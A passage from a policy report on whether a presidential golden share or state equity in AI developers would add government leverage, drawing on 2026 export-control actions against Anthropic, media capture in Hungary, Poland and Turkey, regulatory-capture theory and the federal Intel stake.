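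On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but it did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June the government withdrew all the restrictions, 18 days after imposing them. A short restriction can do a lot of damage and end before any judge has considered it, and this withdrawal probably left the customer's lawsuit with no order to challenge.

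The letter went further than Larkfield's golden share could in two respects. The share covers only new releases, so the president could not use it to recall a model that customers already had. It also does not cover internal use, whereas for two weeks the letter kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 without a licence.

### Requests and promises

The government has also influenced developers without ordering them to act. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary cooperation on testing frontier models before release. On 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, another developer announced that it had shown the government its next models and, at the government's request, would at first release them only to a "small group of trusted partners". Mayer Brown does not name the developer, but it appears to have been OpenAI, and the model appears to have been GPT-5.6.

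The developer described the delay as a "short-term step" that would lead to a wider release within weeks. It may have agreed that the models needed more testing, but the government had also just stopped a competitor's models, which gave the developer a good reason to accept the delay. The public cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

A broader set of promises followed on 29 September, when AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The commitments are voluntary, but the White House now sets deadlines for them. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company could presumably ignore these deadlines legally, but it would break a promise to a president who can buy its products, investigate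 it or restrict its exports.

In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, after both companies found weaknesses in codes that protect the internet. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December, though they had restricted access to the findings. If the report is right, the government tried to influence the companies' internal research, and they did not fully comply. An ordinary golden share does not cover that kind of influence.

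### How a golden share compares

The table compares these powers with Larkfield's golden share over releases. Where there is a case from 2026, the entries for speed and duration describe what happened.

| | DPA order | Supply-chain exclusion | Export-control letter | Request | Golden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A defence need | A finding of supply-chain risk | A finding of risk from foreign access | An official's concern | A planned release |
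| Speed | Probably days; untested on frontier AI | Three days from ultimatum to announcement | Immediate | As fast as the company agrees | Immediate, because silence is enough |
| Duration | Limited by the order and the act's expiry | More than eight months so far | 18 days | As long as the company cooperates | As long as the charter allows |
| Reasons required | The order must serve national defence | Written findings, including that milder measures would not work | A legal ground, which can stay private | None | None, unless the charter requires them |
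| Court review | Available, but the law is unclear | Available, with deference on security | Narrow | Very little to review | Mainly whether the decision is on the list |
| Visibility | Depends on who discloses it | Public in this case | Private until Anthropic disclosed it | Private unless someone discloses it | Private unless the charter requires publication |

The Defense Production Act gives a president more power to make a developer supply something than an ordinary golden share would. A president can also already hurt a developer's business with the government by excluding it from federal contracts. A golden share would matter most for stopping a model's release.

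### Whether a share would add much

Without a golden share, the administration stopped Anthropic's two newest models with a letter and delayed another developer's models by asking. A president who can do that already has considerable leverage over every developer, so a share might add very little. Supporters could argue that it would at least put this power in writing, with a list of the decisions it covers and possibly a deadline.

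On the opposite reading, the law made these actions harder to sustain, and a share would remove that difficulty. The government had to fit Claude into a definition of a supply-chain risk, and it failed under one of the two laws it tried. It also had to treat a conversation with a model as an export. Under Larkfield's charter, the government could refuse without making any such argument.

The difference is clearest if the two powers last for different lengths of time. Larkfield could justify concessions worth up to $3 billion to avoid a 30% chance of a permanent refusal. An export restriction that it expected to last only 18 days, as Anthropic's did, would cost it about $600 million. Avoiding a 30% chance of that would justify concessions of no more than $180 million.

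This calculation assumes that existing powers produce only short interruptions, but the evidence for that is limited. The government, not a court, ended the June restrictions, and legal doubts, complaints from Congress, harm to American customers or better safeguards may each have contributed. The exclusion from military supply chains has lasted much longer. If the full appeals court upholds it, and Commerce replaces its improvised letter with a published rule on dangerous models, a president might be able to block a model for months without a golden share.

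A share would also make retaliation harder to prove. Lin could rely on angry public posts, a thin memo and an email that contradicted the memo. If a president never answered a request for consent, Larkfield could probably still argue that the government was punishing it for its views, since the Constitution also binds the government when it acts as a shareholder. But Larkfield might have no such documents to show a judge.

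On balance, a golden share would add little to a president's power to stop a model for a few weeks, but a great deal to the power to stop one for months without explaining why. Anthropic's draft bill would bar the government from using export controls to stop a model and require it to go to a judge instead. If Congress passed such a bill without restricting golden shares, a president who already held one could use it to avoid going to the judge, so the share would add more power than it would today.

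## State shareholdings and democratic decline in Hungary, Poland and Turkey

Voters in Hungary, Poland and Turkey elected governments that then weakened the courts, the press and other checks on their power, a process called democratic backsliding. All three governments controlled large companies or banks and used them to gain influence over the news media. These cases cover many more years than the US Steel golden share, and in Hungary and Poland they include an election that the government lost. Golden shares played very little part. The governments relied mainly on advertising, loans, purchases and seizures, and the important vetoes came from legislation.

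### Hungary's state advertising

Viktor Orbán was prime minister of Hungary from 1998 to 2002 and from 2010 to 2026. The state owned the national lottery and several transport and utility companies, so his governments could influence large advertising budgets. Bátorfy and Urbán (2019), in *State advertising as an instrument of transformation of the media market*, found that the state supplied 6.6% of newspapers' advertising revenue in 2006 and 26% in 2017. Their data use list prices, so the sums the newspapers received may have been different. After Orbán returned to office in 2010, the conservative daily Magyar Nemzet got more than half of its advertising revenue from the state, while the left-wing Népszabadság got less than 10%.

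Szeidl and Szucs (2017), in *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, tested whether state companies were simply trying to reach conservative customers. They used private advertisers as a comparison, since these also want customers but have less reason to please the government. Under right-wing governments, state companies shifted their advertising in the two main dailies towards Magyar Nemzet by 37 percentage points relative to private companies, but they spent roughly in line with the market under left-wing governments.

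Magyar Nemzet belonged to Lajos Simicska, Orbán's former college roommate, and the timing of three changes in state companies' advertising makes a commercial explanation hard to believe. After the 2010 election, state companies raised the share of their billboard advertising that went to Simicska's companies from 30% to over 80%. Billboards carry no articles, so the state companies can't have been supporting journalism they agreed with. In 2011 Simicska's group bought Metropol, a free newspaper, and within a month state companies had raised its share of their print advertising from 20% to 50%. After Simicska and Orbán quarrelled in public in February 2015, the share of state companies' print advertising going to Simicska's two dailies fell from 60% to 20%. Private advertisers made no similar changes.

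Coverage of government corruption also changed. Magyar Nemzet published few articles about it before the quarrel and far more afterwards, almost as many as the left-wing daily. The news site Origo published fewer after an investor group close to the government bought it in 2016. The published version of the study, *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (2021), concludes that both the owners' own beliefs and the exchange of favours affected coverage. It also finds that targeted advertising can change who owns the media, because it makes a newspaper more profitable for a friend of the government than for anyone else.

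After 2015 Orbán's allies had to build a new group of media companies. According to Bátorfy and Urbán, 14 people close to the government controlled nearly 500 titles by 2018. One, the daily Magyar Idők, probably sold fewer than 10,000 copies and got almost all its advertising revenue from the state. In 2015 the state-owned export-import bank also reportedly lent money to a company owned by Andrew Vajna, a government commissioner, to buy TV2, one of the country's two main commercial channels.

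### Hungary's mergers and radio licences

The Hungarian government did have vetoes, though not through shares. Large media mergers needed the consent of the Media Council, a regulator whose members were all nominees of Orbán's party, Fidesz. In 2011 the council refused to let two foreign publishers, Ringier and Axel Springer, merge their Hungarian businesses. They got permission in 2014 after selling some of their newspapers, including most of Népszabadság, to a group owned by the Austrian investor Heinrich Pecina. In 2016 Pecina closed Népszabadság and sold its parent company, Mediaworks, to Lőrinc Mészáros, a friend of Orbán's. The council may not have planned this outcome in 2011, but its refusal led to the sale that made it possible.

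A much larger merger escaped review. In November 2018 most of the pro-government owners donated their outlets to the new Central European Press and Media Foundation, known by its Hungarian initials as KESMA. Orbán signed a decree declaring the merger to be of "national strategic importance", which prevented the competition authority from examining it. The state owned no part of KESMA but helped it by buying advertising and exempting it from a rule that applied to other publishers.

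Radio stations depended on the council even more, because they needed its permission to broadcast. The council refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, citing minor breaches of reporting rules. Klubrádió lost its Budapest frequency in February 2021 and could continue only online.

Fidesz and its allies eventually controlled about 80% of the media market, according to an independent analysis cited in ABC News' *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting after Orbán’s defeat* (2026). Hungary fell from 23rd to 68th in Reporters Without Borders' press freedom ranking between 2010 and 2025. The ranking also covers factors other than ownership and advertising, such as the threat of prosecution, so those two cannot account for the whole fall.

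### A Polish oil company buys the regional press

In Poland, the government used a company it only partly owned. The state held about 27.5% of the oil company Orlen when Orlen agreed to buy the publisher Polska Press from its German owner in December 2020. Orlen's rules strengthened that stake by capping every shareholder except the state at 10% of the total votes, according to the company's *Specjalne uprawnienia kontrolne i prawa głosu*. A rival with 40% of the shares would still have had only 10% of the votes, against the state's 27.5%.

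The purchase gave Orlen 20 of Poland's 24 regional dailies, 120 weeklies and hundreds of websites, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish state oil giant completes media takeover* (2021). Orlen's chief executive, Daniel Obajtek, had been mayor of a small rural community before rising quickly through state companies under the governing Law and Justice party (PiS). He said Orlen planned no layoffs and promised it would not interfere with the newspapers' content.

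Orlen completed its takeover of Polska Press in March 2021. By 14 July it had dismissed its fourteenth newspaper editor, according to Notes from Poland's *Fourteenth newspaper editor dismissed since Polish state oil giant media takeover* (2021), and many of the replacements had worked for state radio or television. The press freedom group ECPMF, which counts slightly differently, found that 14 of the 15 regional editors-in-chief had left under pressure. It cites interviews with current and former journalists who described a shift towards PiS before elections. *Orlen's Takeover of Polska Press*, by the CMPF, a research centre at the European University Institute, also mentions reports that editors were told what to publish. The replacement of editors is well documented, but none of these sources measures the change in coverage as precisely as the Hungarian study does.

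Poland's competition authority approved the purchase because Orlen's business did not overlap with the publisher's. But CMPF points out that Orlen also owned a newspaper distributor and an advertising agency, and was one of the country's biggest state-owned advertisers. In April 2021 a Warsaw court suspended the approval while it considered an appeal by the human rights ombudsman. Orlen kept replacing editors anyway, and MFRR's *Poland*, an alert from a European press freedom project, lists eight departures up to its publication. The court rejected the appeal in 2022.

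PiS had promised a law to reduce foreign ownership of the media but never passed one. Orlen's purchase partly achieved that aim without a vote in parliament.

### Turkey's loans, seizures and wealth fund

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey's prime minister from 2003 and president from 2014, gained influence over the media partly through state banks. In 2007 a state agency, the Savings Deposit Insurance Fund, seized the newspaper Sabah and the television channel ATV in a dispute over their former owner's debts. Çalık Holding, a company run by Erdoğan's son-in-law, was the only bidder and agreed to pay $1.1 billion. Two state-controlled banks, Halkbank and VakıfBank, lent it $750 million of that sum.

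The same thing happened on a similar scale in 2018, when Doğan, then Turkey's leading private media group, sold the newspaper Hürriyet, the channel CNN Türk and other outlets to the pro-government Demirören group for about $900 million. The wholly state-owned Ziraat Bank provided much of the money. Doğan was already under heavy pressure, including a tax fine of about $2.5 billion in 2009. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe found that government-affiliated media, both public and private, gave the president and his party excessive coverage before the June 2018 election. Demirören had owned the outlets for only weeks by then, so the sale can explain only a small part of that finding.

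Turkish authorities could also take control of companies without finding a buyer. In October 2015, days before an election, a court put trustees in charge of Koza İpek, a conglomerate whose television channels criticised the government. After the failed coup of July 2016, the government closed 131 media outlets by a single emergency decree. It also gave the Savings Deposit Insurance Fund control of companies accused of links to the movement it blamed for the coup. Within a year the fund was running almost a thousand companies with assets of about $11 billion. Most had nothing to do with the media, but the seizures gave other businesspeople a strong reason to avoid the opposition.

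The government set up the Turkey Wealth Fund in August 2016, and early the next year gave it Ziraat Bank, 51% of Halkbank and 49% of Turkish Airlines, among other holdings. Erdoğan made himself its chairman in September 2018. The fund is exempt from inspection by the Court of Accounts, which audits most public bodies for parliament. In 2020 it bought 26.2% of Turkcell, the largest mobile operator, with special rights to nominate five of the nine directors. The fund therefore controls Turkcell with a minority stake, although there is less evidence about the political effects of this than about those of the media sales.

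### After the governments lost

Orbán lost the April 2026 election, and Péter Magyar became prime minister in May. State advertising for Fidesz's media soon dried up, and the business that depended on it collapsed. Mediaworks gave hundreds of journalists notice in June, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Orban’s Media Empire Implodes After Election Defeat* (2026). Magyar Nemzet, the former Magyar Idők, which took its current name after the original Magyar Nemzet closed, dismissed half its staff and announced it would appear only weekly from August. The news site PestiSrácok dismissed all its staff, according to Novinky's *V Maďarsku kolabují média, která podporovala Orbánovu vládu* (2026).

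Zoltán Tanács, the science and technology minister, argued that the group had never been viable without public money (quoted in Bábel, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán a fideszes médiabirodalom összeomlásáról*). Tanács is a political opponent, but the speed of the collapse supports his claim. The owners may also have had less reason to cover the losses once their newspapers could no longer help a government that gave them contracts.

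At first, the new government also used its control of the state broadcaster bluntly. It suspended public radio and television news and displayed an on-screen apology for years of lying. The broadcasts have since resumed under largely new management. The governing party and the opposition now each nominate half of the Media Council, and parliament elects the council's president after an open application process. The reorganisation of public media has been more ambiguous. Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) reports that the reform writes independence into law but also centralises control, and that it could cut up to 160 jobs.

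Poland has moved more slowly. PiS lost its majority in October 2023, and the new government used the state's votes to replace Orlen's supervisory board. But Orlen still owns Polska Press three years later. In August 2026 it said it still planned to sell the publisher, according to Press.pl's *Orlen twierdzi, że nadal chce sprzedać Polska Press*. Two months earlier, Press.pl's *Polska Press raczej nie zmieni właściciela przed wyborami parlamentarnymi* reported that Polska Press was still struggling to become profitable and might stay with Orlen until the current parliament ended.

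The procedure for choosing the publisher's managers has become more open. A competition for seats on its board drew 80 applications in 2024, and more than a dozen people applied to be chief executive in 2026, according to Wirtualnemedia.pl's *Tyle osób chce być prezesem Polska Press. Orlen nie podaje terminu* (2026). Robert Feluś got the job in October. An open competition makes it harder to appoint a party loyalist. But the state's stake in Orlen has grown to 49.9% through mergers, according to Poland Insight's *State Treasury Reshapes Orlen Supervisory Board*, so a future government would start with more shareholder votes than PiS had when Orlen bought the newspapers.

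In December 2024 the new Polish government also gave itself a veto over who could buy the country's two largest private broadcasters, TVN and Polsat, by adding them to a list of strategic companies. It feared that a buyer friendly to Russia or to Orbán might acquire them. This was a respectable reason, but later governments could use the same veto for other purposes.

Turkey has had no comparable change. Erdoğan remains president, and the wealth fund and the pro-government media groups remain important.

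### How much of the harm came from vetoes

The table separates the instruments the three governments used.

| Instrument | Example | What the government gained | Was it a veto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | Orlen's ownership of Polska Press | The ability to replace editors | No |
| Minority stake with special rights | The state's holdings in Orlen and Turkcell | Control without owning most of the shares | No, though Orlen's cap limited other shareholders |
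| Credit | State bank loans for Sabah, ATV and Hürriyet | Influence over who could afford to buy | No |
| Advertising | Hungary's lottery and utilities | Income for friendly outlets and losses for critical ones | No |
| Seizure | Koza İpek's television channels | Direct control or closure | No |
| Regulatory consent | Hungary's Media Council | The power to stop a merger or a broadcast | Yes, under legislation |

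None of the important episodes depended on a golden share. The Polish state held something very close to one in the gas company PGNiG. According to PGNiG's *Special control rights*, gas import contracts and strategic investments needed the state's written approval, whatever the other shareholders wanted. That right does not feature in accounts of how PiS weakened Polish democracy. The state might have damaged the economy by refusing to approve a gas contract, but it could not have removed an editor that way.

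This is good evidence that ownership, money and the power to appoint people are more useful against the press than a veto over a company's structure. But vetoes can still do harm. Klubrádió lost its frequency because a regulator could refuse permission. The statute that gave the regulator this power included stated grounds and a right of appeal, but those safeguards were too weak when one party had chosen every member of the regulator.

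### Cause or instrument

State shareholdings did not begin Hungary's democratic decline. Orbán's first government directed state advertising to the newspaper Magyar Nemzet, whose ten largest advertisers in early 2002 were all state institutions, but still lost that year's election. Under the left-wing governments of 2002 to 2010, state companies followed the market in placing their advertising, even though the state still owned the lottery and the utilities. The main difference in 2010 was that Orbán's party, Fidesz, won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution and fill the Media Council by itself.

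The order of events in Poland supports the same conclusion. PiS moved against the constitutional court and public television within months of winning power in 2015, five years before Orlen bought Polska Press. PiS also didn't invent the voting cap that protected the state's position. The bank PKO Bank Polski already had a similar rule, with a similar exemption for the state, in 2013. Earlier governments had kept these rights for ordinary economic reasons, and PiS later used them for political purposes.

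Of the three countries, Turkey is where state shareholdings most plausibly contributed to the early stages of democratic decline. State banks financed the sale of the newspaper Sabah and the television channel ATV in 2008, a decade before the American research group Freedom House lowered the country's rating from "partly free" to "not free". A larger pro-government press may therefore have helped Erdoğan to remove other checks later. It would be very difficult to separate that effect from those of economic growth, the coup attempt and Erdoğan's popularity.

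On balance, the holdings made it easier for governments that already wanted to weaken their opponents to do so. Orbán could finance news outlets that had few paying readers, and PiS could obtain newspapers without passing the law it had promised. Both parties still lost power, PiS in 2023 despite owning most of the regional dailies through Orlen, and Fidesz in 2026 despite controlling most of the media market.

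### Britain's special shares

The British government has held special shares in the weapons maker BAE Systems and the engine maker Rolls-Royce since it privatised them in the 1980s. The shares protect rules in each company's articles of association, including a 15% cap on any one foreign investor's votes and nationality requirements for directors. The government can also block the sale of Rolls-Royce's nuclear business. The shares do not let it choose either company's chief executive or decide where either company advertises.

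The government has been willing to use this power. When BAE wanted to merge with the European aerospace company EADS in 2012, the defence secretary threatened a veto unless the deal limited French and German state influence. The companies abandoned the merger after the three governments failed to agree. As with US Steel's Granite City plant, the threat may have been enough without an actual veto, although German opposition probably did more to end the deal. The dispute was about who would control a weapons maker, and it posed no particular threat to the government's critics.

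Britain differs from the other three countries in both the design of the shares and the strength of its institutions, so this comparison alone cannot show which matters more. Two other cases help a little. Norway's state owns 67% of the oil company Equinor, which gives it far more control than a special share would, and Norway remains one of the world's most stable democracies. Poland's state had a narrow veto over PGNiG while PiS was weakening the courts, and that veto seems to have done no political harm. The serious damage occurred where a government that wanted to weaken its critics also had broad power over companies. With so few cases, this is only a rough pattern, but it suggests that either strong institutions or narrow state rights over companies can provide some protection.

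### From newspapers to AI developers

The most directly transferable lesson is that a government can grant or refuse consent selectively. Hungary's government stopped two foreign publishers from merging, then exempted its friends from similar review. A president with golden shares in several AI developers could likewise refuse a merger that Larkfield wanted and approve a larger one for a donor's company. Each decision might look reasonable on its own, so a court or a journalist would need to compare them. Publishing all approvals as well as refusals would allow this comparison.

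The Polish case suggests that adding powers to a golden share is risky. Orlen changed its newspapers by replacing their editors, and Larkfield's golden share gives the president no such power. A right to approve the chief executive would come much closer. A new chief executive could decide how the company trained its models to discuss elections or the president, and could replace researchers who objected. Promises of independence would offer little protection. Obajtek's lasted only a few months, and Orlen replaced the editors despite a court's suspension of the takeover.

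State advertising is a less useful comparison, because a Hungarian daily with falling sales could not easily replace the state's money, while a leading AI developer sells to businesses and individuals around the world. A government can hurt such a company by refusing to buy from it, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, but is less likely to leave it short of money. A small or heavily indebted developer would be more vulnerable.

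But in one respect, a veto over releases would be stronger than any power Orbán had over the printed press. Népszabadság lost state advertising but could still print without the government's permission, whereas Larkfield would need permission for every new model. That would put it in the position of Klubrádió, except that a radio station can move online, while a developer has nowhere else to release a model.

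Changes to an AI model could also be harder to notice. Polish readers could learn the names of the editors Orlen dismissed, and researchers could count Hungarian articles about corruption before and after a sale. A developer that wanted the president's consent could alter its model's answers for millions of people overnight, without dismissing anyone. Outsiders could still test the model with the same political questions before and after each release, much as Szeidl and Szucs compared newspapers, but they would need access to the old version, which the developer might have withdrawn.

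The Media Council is also relevant to proposals for a statutory block instead of a golden share. Hungary had a law, a regulator and courts, but Fidesz chose the regulator's members. An American agency that reports to a cabinet secretary would start with a similar weakness. Hungary's new rule, which lets the opposition nominate half the council, is one way to reduce that weakness, though an evenly divided body may struggle to act quickly against a dangerous model.

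## Whether the state would discipline AI companies or protect them

Hungary's Media Council used its power over mergers and licences to hold back some companies and help others. Governments protect companies from competitors, safety rules and sometimes bankruptcy. A government that owned shares in an AI developer would have a financial reason to protect it. Supporters of a veto over AI developers mostly assume, however, that the US government would use it to restrain those companies.

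### Capture and how to prove it

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An industry can ask the state for money, fixed prices, limits on new competitors or help against substitute products. Money is the most obvious request but often not the best, because newcomers will arrive to claim a share. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion a year. Stigler thought $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery.

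Stigler tested the theory on state weight limits for trucks. Every US state had such limits by the early 1930s, and railroads wanted them strict because trucks were taking their business. If interests explained the rules, limits should have been looser where many farmers owned trucks, and where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances that trucks could not yet cover. Both patterns appeared in the data. Together with road quality, these two factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

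The theory is easy to overextend. An essay that ProMarket published for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among the theory's weaknesses. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars often infer capture from who benefits from a regulation. One economist noticed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to a limit on cotton dust, and concluded that the firms wanted to keep newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any American law could also explain why the firms stopped asking.

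New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes their own definition, which is much stricter. Regulation must repeatedly favour the industry over the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To count an AI rule that helped OpenAI as capture, somebody would have to show that the public lost by it, that this kept happening and that OpenAI had worked to bring it about.

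### When each side steers the other

A veto could let companies steer the state through regulatory capture, or let a president steer the companies by using it as leverage. The remedies for these two problems can conflict, since a regulator strong enough to ignore Larkfield's lobbyists may also be strong enough to bully the company.

The state can discipline and protect an AI company in the same bargain. Suppose the president wants Larkfield's models to give more favourable answers about the administration, and Larkfield wants the government to review a rival's next model slowly. If they trade these favours, each has influenced the other, and the arrangement harms the rival and the public. Hungary's pro-government media foundation, KESMA, had a similar relationship with the government, from which it received advertising.

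A bargain like this is hard to fit into the strict definition, because Larkfield and the president both wanted the deal and each could truthfully say that the other did. Investigators who looked only for corporate lobbying, or only for political threats, would probably miss the other party's role.

### OpenAI's 5%

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had held early-stage talks about giving the US government 5% of the company. Sam Altman wanted every leading US developer to put the same share of its stock into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that the news came six days after OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without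 approval.

OpenAI presents a government stake in the company as a way to share the gains from AI. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favour with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. Sebastian Mallaby suspects a financial motive. He argues in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast with Patterson, that the stake would reassure investors, before OpenAI sold shares to the public, that the government would keep giving the company contracts. These motives are compatible. Altman had been raising the idea since early 2025, well before the dispute over GPT-5.6.

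Anthropic has not publicly ruled out giving the government a stake, but in June it said that it was not involved in talks about doing so, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI*. After the Financial Times report, a source said Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake, and the company declined to comment (The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*). Axios notes that Anthropic has proposed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would also give the public a share in the economy's gains.

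Nat Purser, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, made the main objection to such a stake. A government that owned part of a developer might hesitate to impose or enforce safety rules that would lower the value of its shares.

A government that owned shares in OpenAI would be tempted not to delay its models, because a delay could lower the value of those shares. OpenAI's funding round in March valued it at $852 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. If a delay led investors to cut the company's value by 10%, or $85.2 billion, that stake would lose $4.26 billion. The 50% stake in the Sanders bill would lose $42.6 billion.

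For the Treasury, $4.26 billion is a small sum, about five hours of federal spending at more than $7 trillion a year. It would be worth losing if the delay removed even a 1% chance of a disaster costing $426 billion. The government already has a financial interest in developers because it taxes corporate profits at 21%, though a company that makes losses pays little or nothing.

But a stake in one company gives the government a reason to favour that company, which a general tax does not. If OpenAI's customers move to a rival during the delay, the rival's taxes may eventually replace OpenAI's, but the government's OpenAI shares still lose value. Altman's plan for equal stakes in every leading developer would reduce this problem. If rivals gained $60 billion of the $85.2 billion that OpenAI lost, the government's net loss would be 5% of the remaining $25.2 billion, or $1.26 billion. The government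 would then have little reason to protect OpenAI from Anthropic, though it would still have a reason to protect all the leading developers from a strict safety law or from a new competitor in which it owned nothing.

The loss could also matter more to voters than to the Treasury. Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put any AI shares into Trump Accounts, which are savings accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Mallaby calculated that 5% of the twelve largest American AI companies, broadly defined to include Apple, would be worth a little under $20,000 for each citizen under 18. A rule that cut those companies' value by 10% would therefore take almost $2,000 from every child's account. A president could find this loss much harder to defend than one in the federal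 accounts.

### A share with no economic value

A golden share like the one in US Steel avoids the financial conflict because it has no claim on the company's value. If the president refused a release and Larkfield lost 10% of its value, the government's share would lose nothing. For people who want the state to restrain developers, this is the best argument for a golden share over ordinary equity.

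However, it removes only the government's conflict of interest, and officials can own shares themselves. Accounts in Trump's own name began buying Intel stock in March 2026, months after his administration acquired its stake in the company (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*). Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says a trust managed by his children holds his assets. But a veto holder with a personal stake in Larkfield could lose a larger share of their wealth from a refusal than the Treasury would with a 5% stake in OpenAI.

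A golden share can also protect an industry through its terms. The price floor in US Steel's charter is close to price-fixing, the last item on Stigler's list. An AI developer's charter could similarly bar it from selling access too cheaply, which rival developers would welcome because it would limit price competition.

### State backing and new competitors

Investors might treat any government stake in a company as a promise to rescue it. Suppose Larkfield wants to borrow $20 billion for data centres and lenders would normally charge 8%. If they think the president would not let the company fail, they may accept 7%. Larkfield would save $200 million a year without the government spending anything, while a rival that lenders don't expect the president to rescue would still pay 8%. Lincicome (2026) warns in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that this effect makes it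 harder for companies without government backing to raise money.

A veto might have this effect even without equity. A president who has stopped Larkfield from selling itself to a stronger company will get some of the blame if it then goes bankrupt. But governments also rescue companies they have never owned. Washington had no stake in the insurer AIG or in General Motors when it decided, in the financial crisis of 2008, that they were too important to fail. It ended up with about 92% of AIG and 60% of General Motors, by Rebecca Patterson's figures on the podcast. Lenders may already think the largest AI developers are too important to fail, in which case a golden share would change less.

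Approval rules can also burden new companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that drug-safety tests and bank regulations have high fixed costs, which established firms can bear more easily than small ones. If each release required $20 million of testing, that would be 0.2% of the value of a release worth $10 billion to Larkfield and 20% of one worth $100 million to a start-up. Larkfield might support the rule because it burdened start-ups more, or because the tests were useful.

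This objection applies more to legislation than to golden shares. A golden share binds only the company that issues it, so a start-up could release its models while Larkfield waited for consent. The start-up could still be at a disadvantage, because customers or federal agencies might treat the share as a mark of official approval. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* suggests that if the government held equity with board seats, companies could also use its directors to lobby for new barriers to entry.

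### Intel and the federal portfolio

The US government's recent investments offer some evidence about how it treats companies it partly owns. Hillman (2026), in *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, counted 37 announced deals worth $27.6 billion by the end of July. By October the total was 40 or 43, depending on the source, and no agency publishes an official list (Ehsan 2026, *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*). Some of these deals are still only letters of intent. On 22 October, for example, the Commerce Department offered research money to four companies, including two trying to build fusion reactors, in return for non-voting minority stakes.

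Intel is by far the government's most valuable holding. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded the company. Ehsan calculated that the shares were worth about $40.6 billion on 27 October 2026. Lincicome wrote in August that the other investments had returned little.

The terms suggested that the government would leave Intel alone. Intel announced that the government would have no rights to information and would vote with the board on most matters. The government also gave up its right to recover an earlier $2.2 billion grant, or to share in the profits from it, so in one respect it had less power over Intel as a shareholder than as a donor. But it got an option to buy another 5% of Intel if the company gave up majority ownership of its chip factories.

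The relationship has been much closer than those terms suggest. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026) reports that Tan, Intel's chief executive, called Lutnick before announcing a $15 billion sale of new stock in August 2026, and that Lutnick approved of the idea. The published terms did not require the call. A company may reasonably consult its largest shareholder before diluting that shareholder's stake, but Intel's largest shareholder is the government, which also sets export rules and awards subsidies.

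The government has also sought customers for Intel. Lincicome cites reports that Trump and Lutnick pressed Apple's chief executive to have chips made in Intel's factories when he came to the White House to ask for a tariff exemption. Apple got the exemption, and ten months later Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel. Nvidia and SpaceX have also announced arrangements with Intel, reportedly under similar pressure. If these reports are right, the state used its power over other companies to help the one it partly owned.

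This is favouritism, but it doesn't clearly meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Intel clearly benefited, but whether the public lost is disputed, because the United States depends heavily on factories in Taiwan for advanced chips and has good reason to want an alternative. There is also little evidence that Intel organised the campaign, and Trump's announcement of the Apple deal reportedly surprised Intel's executives.

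Other holdings raise similar suspicions. The Pentagon invested $1 billion in the rocket-motor business of the defence contractor L3Harris. Three months later, L3Harris received two contracts that it described as its largest to date. The order of events proves little, since the Pentagon presumably invested because it wanted more rocket motors. An investigator would need to know whether a better supplier lost, and the government has made such questions hard to answer. The 2008 bank rescue fund had a special inspector general and a congressional oversight panel, but Roytburg found nothing comparable for the current portfolio.

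Intel also complicates the idea that ownership brings control. By Mallaby's estimate, the company has shed about 15% of its workforce since the government bought its stake. At US Steel, where the government holds only a golden share with no monetary value, the administration intervened to keep 800 workers processing slabs. The politics of the two industries may explain the difference, but it also fits the kind of stake the government held in each company. Equity gave the government a reason to want Intel to be profitable, while the golden share let it overrule a decision that would have saved US Steel money.

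### R Street's history of state ownership

R Street claims much more broadly that government ownership of important technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". None of the three European cases it offers supports the whole claim.

Deutsche Telekom, in which the German state kept a large stake after privatisation, protected its old copper network and lobbied against competition while Germany fell behind in broadband. R Street contrasts this with competitive Scandinavian markets. But the Norwegian state owns just over half of Telenor, and the Swedish state is the largest shareholder in Telia, so state ownership alone cannot explain the difference. A private company with a profitable old network would also have had reason to defend it.

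Airbus is a better example of political interference. When its A380 airliner ran more than two years late, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's factories would lose jobs, and the company's chief executive called such interference "a poison". R Street admits that the overall results are mixed, but that understates Airbus's success. The company started from nothing and delivered more aircraft than Boeing every year from 2019 to 2025.

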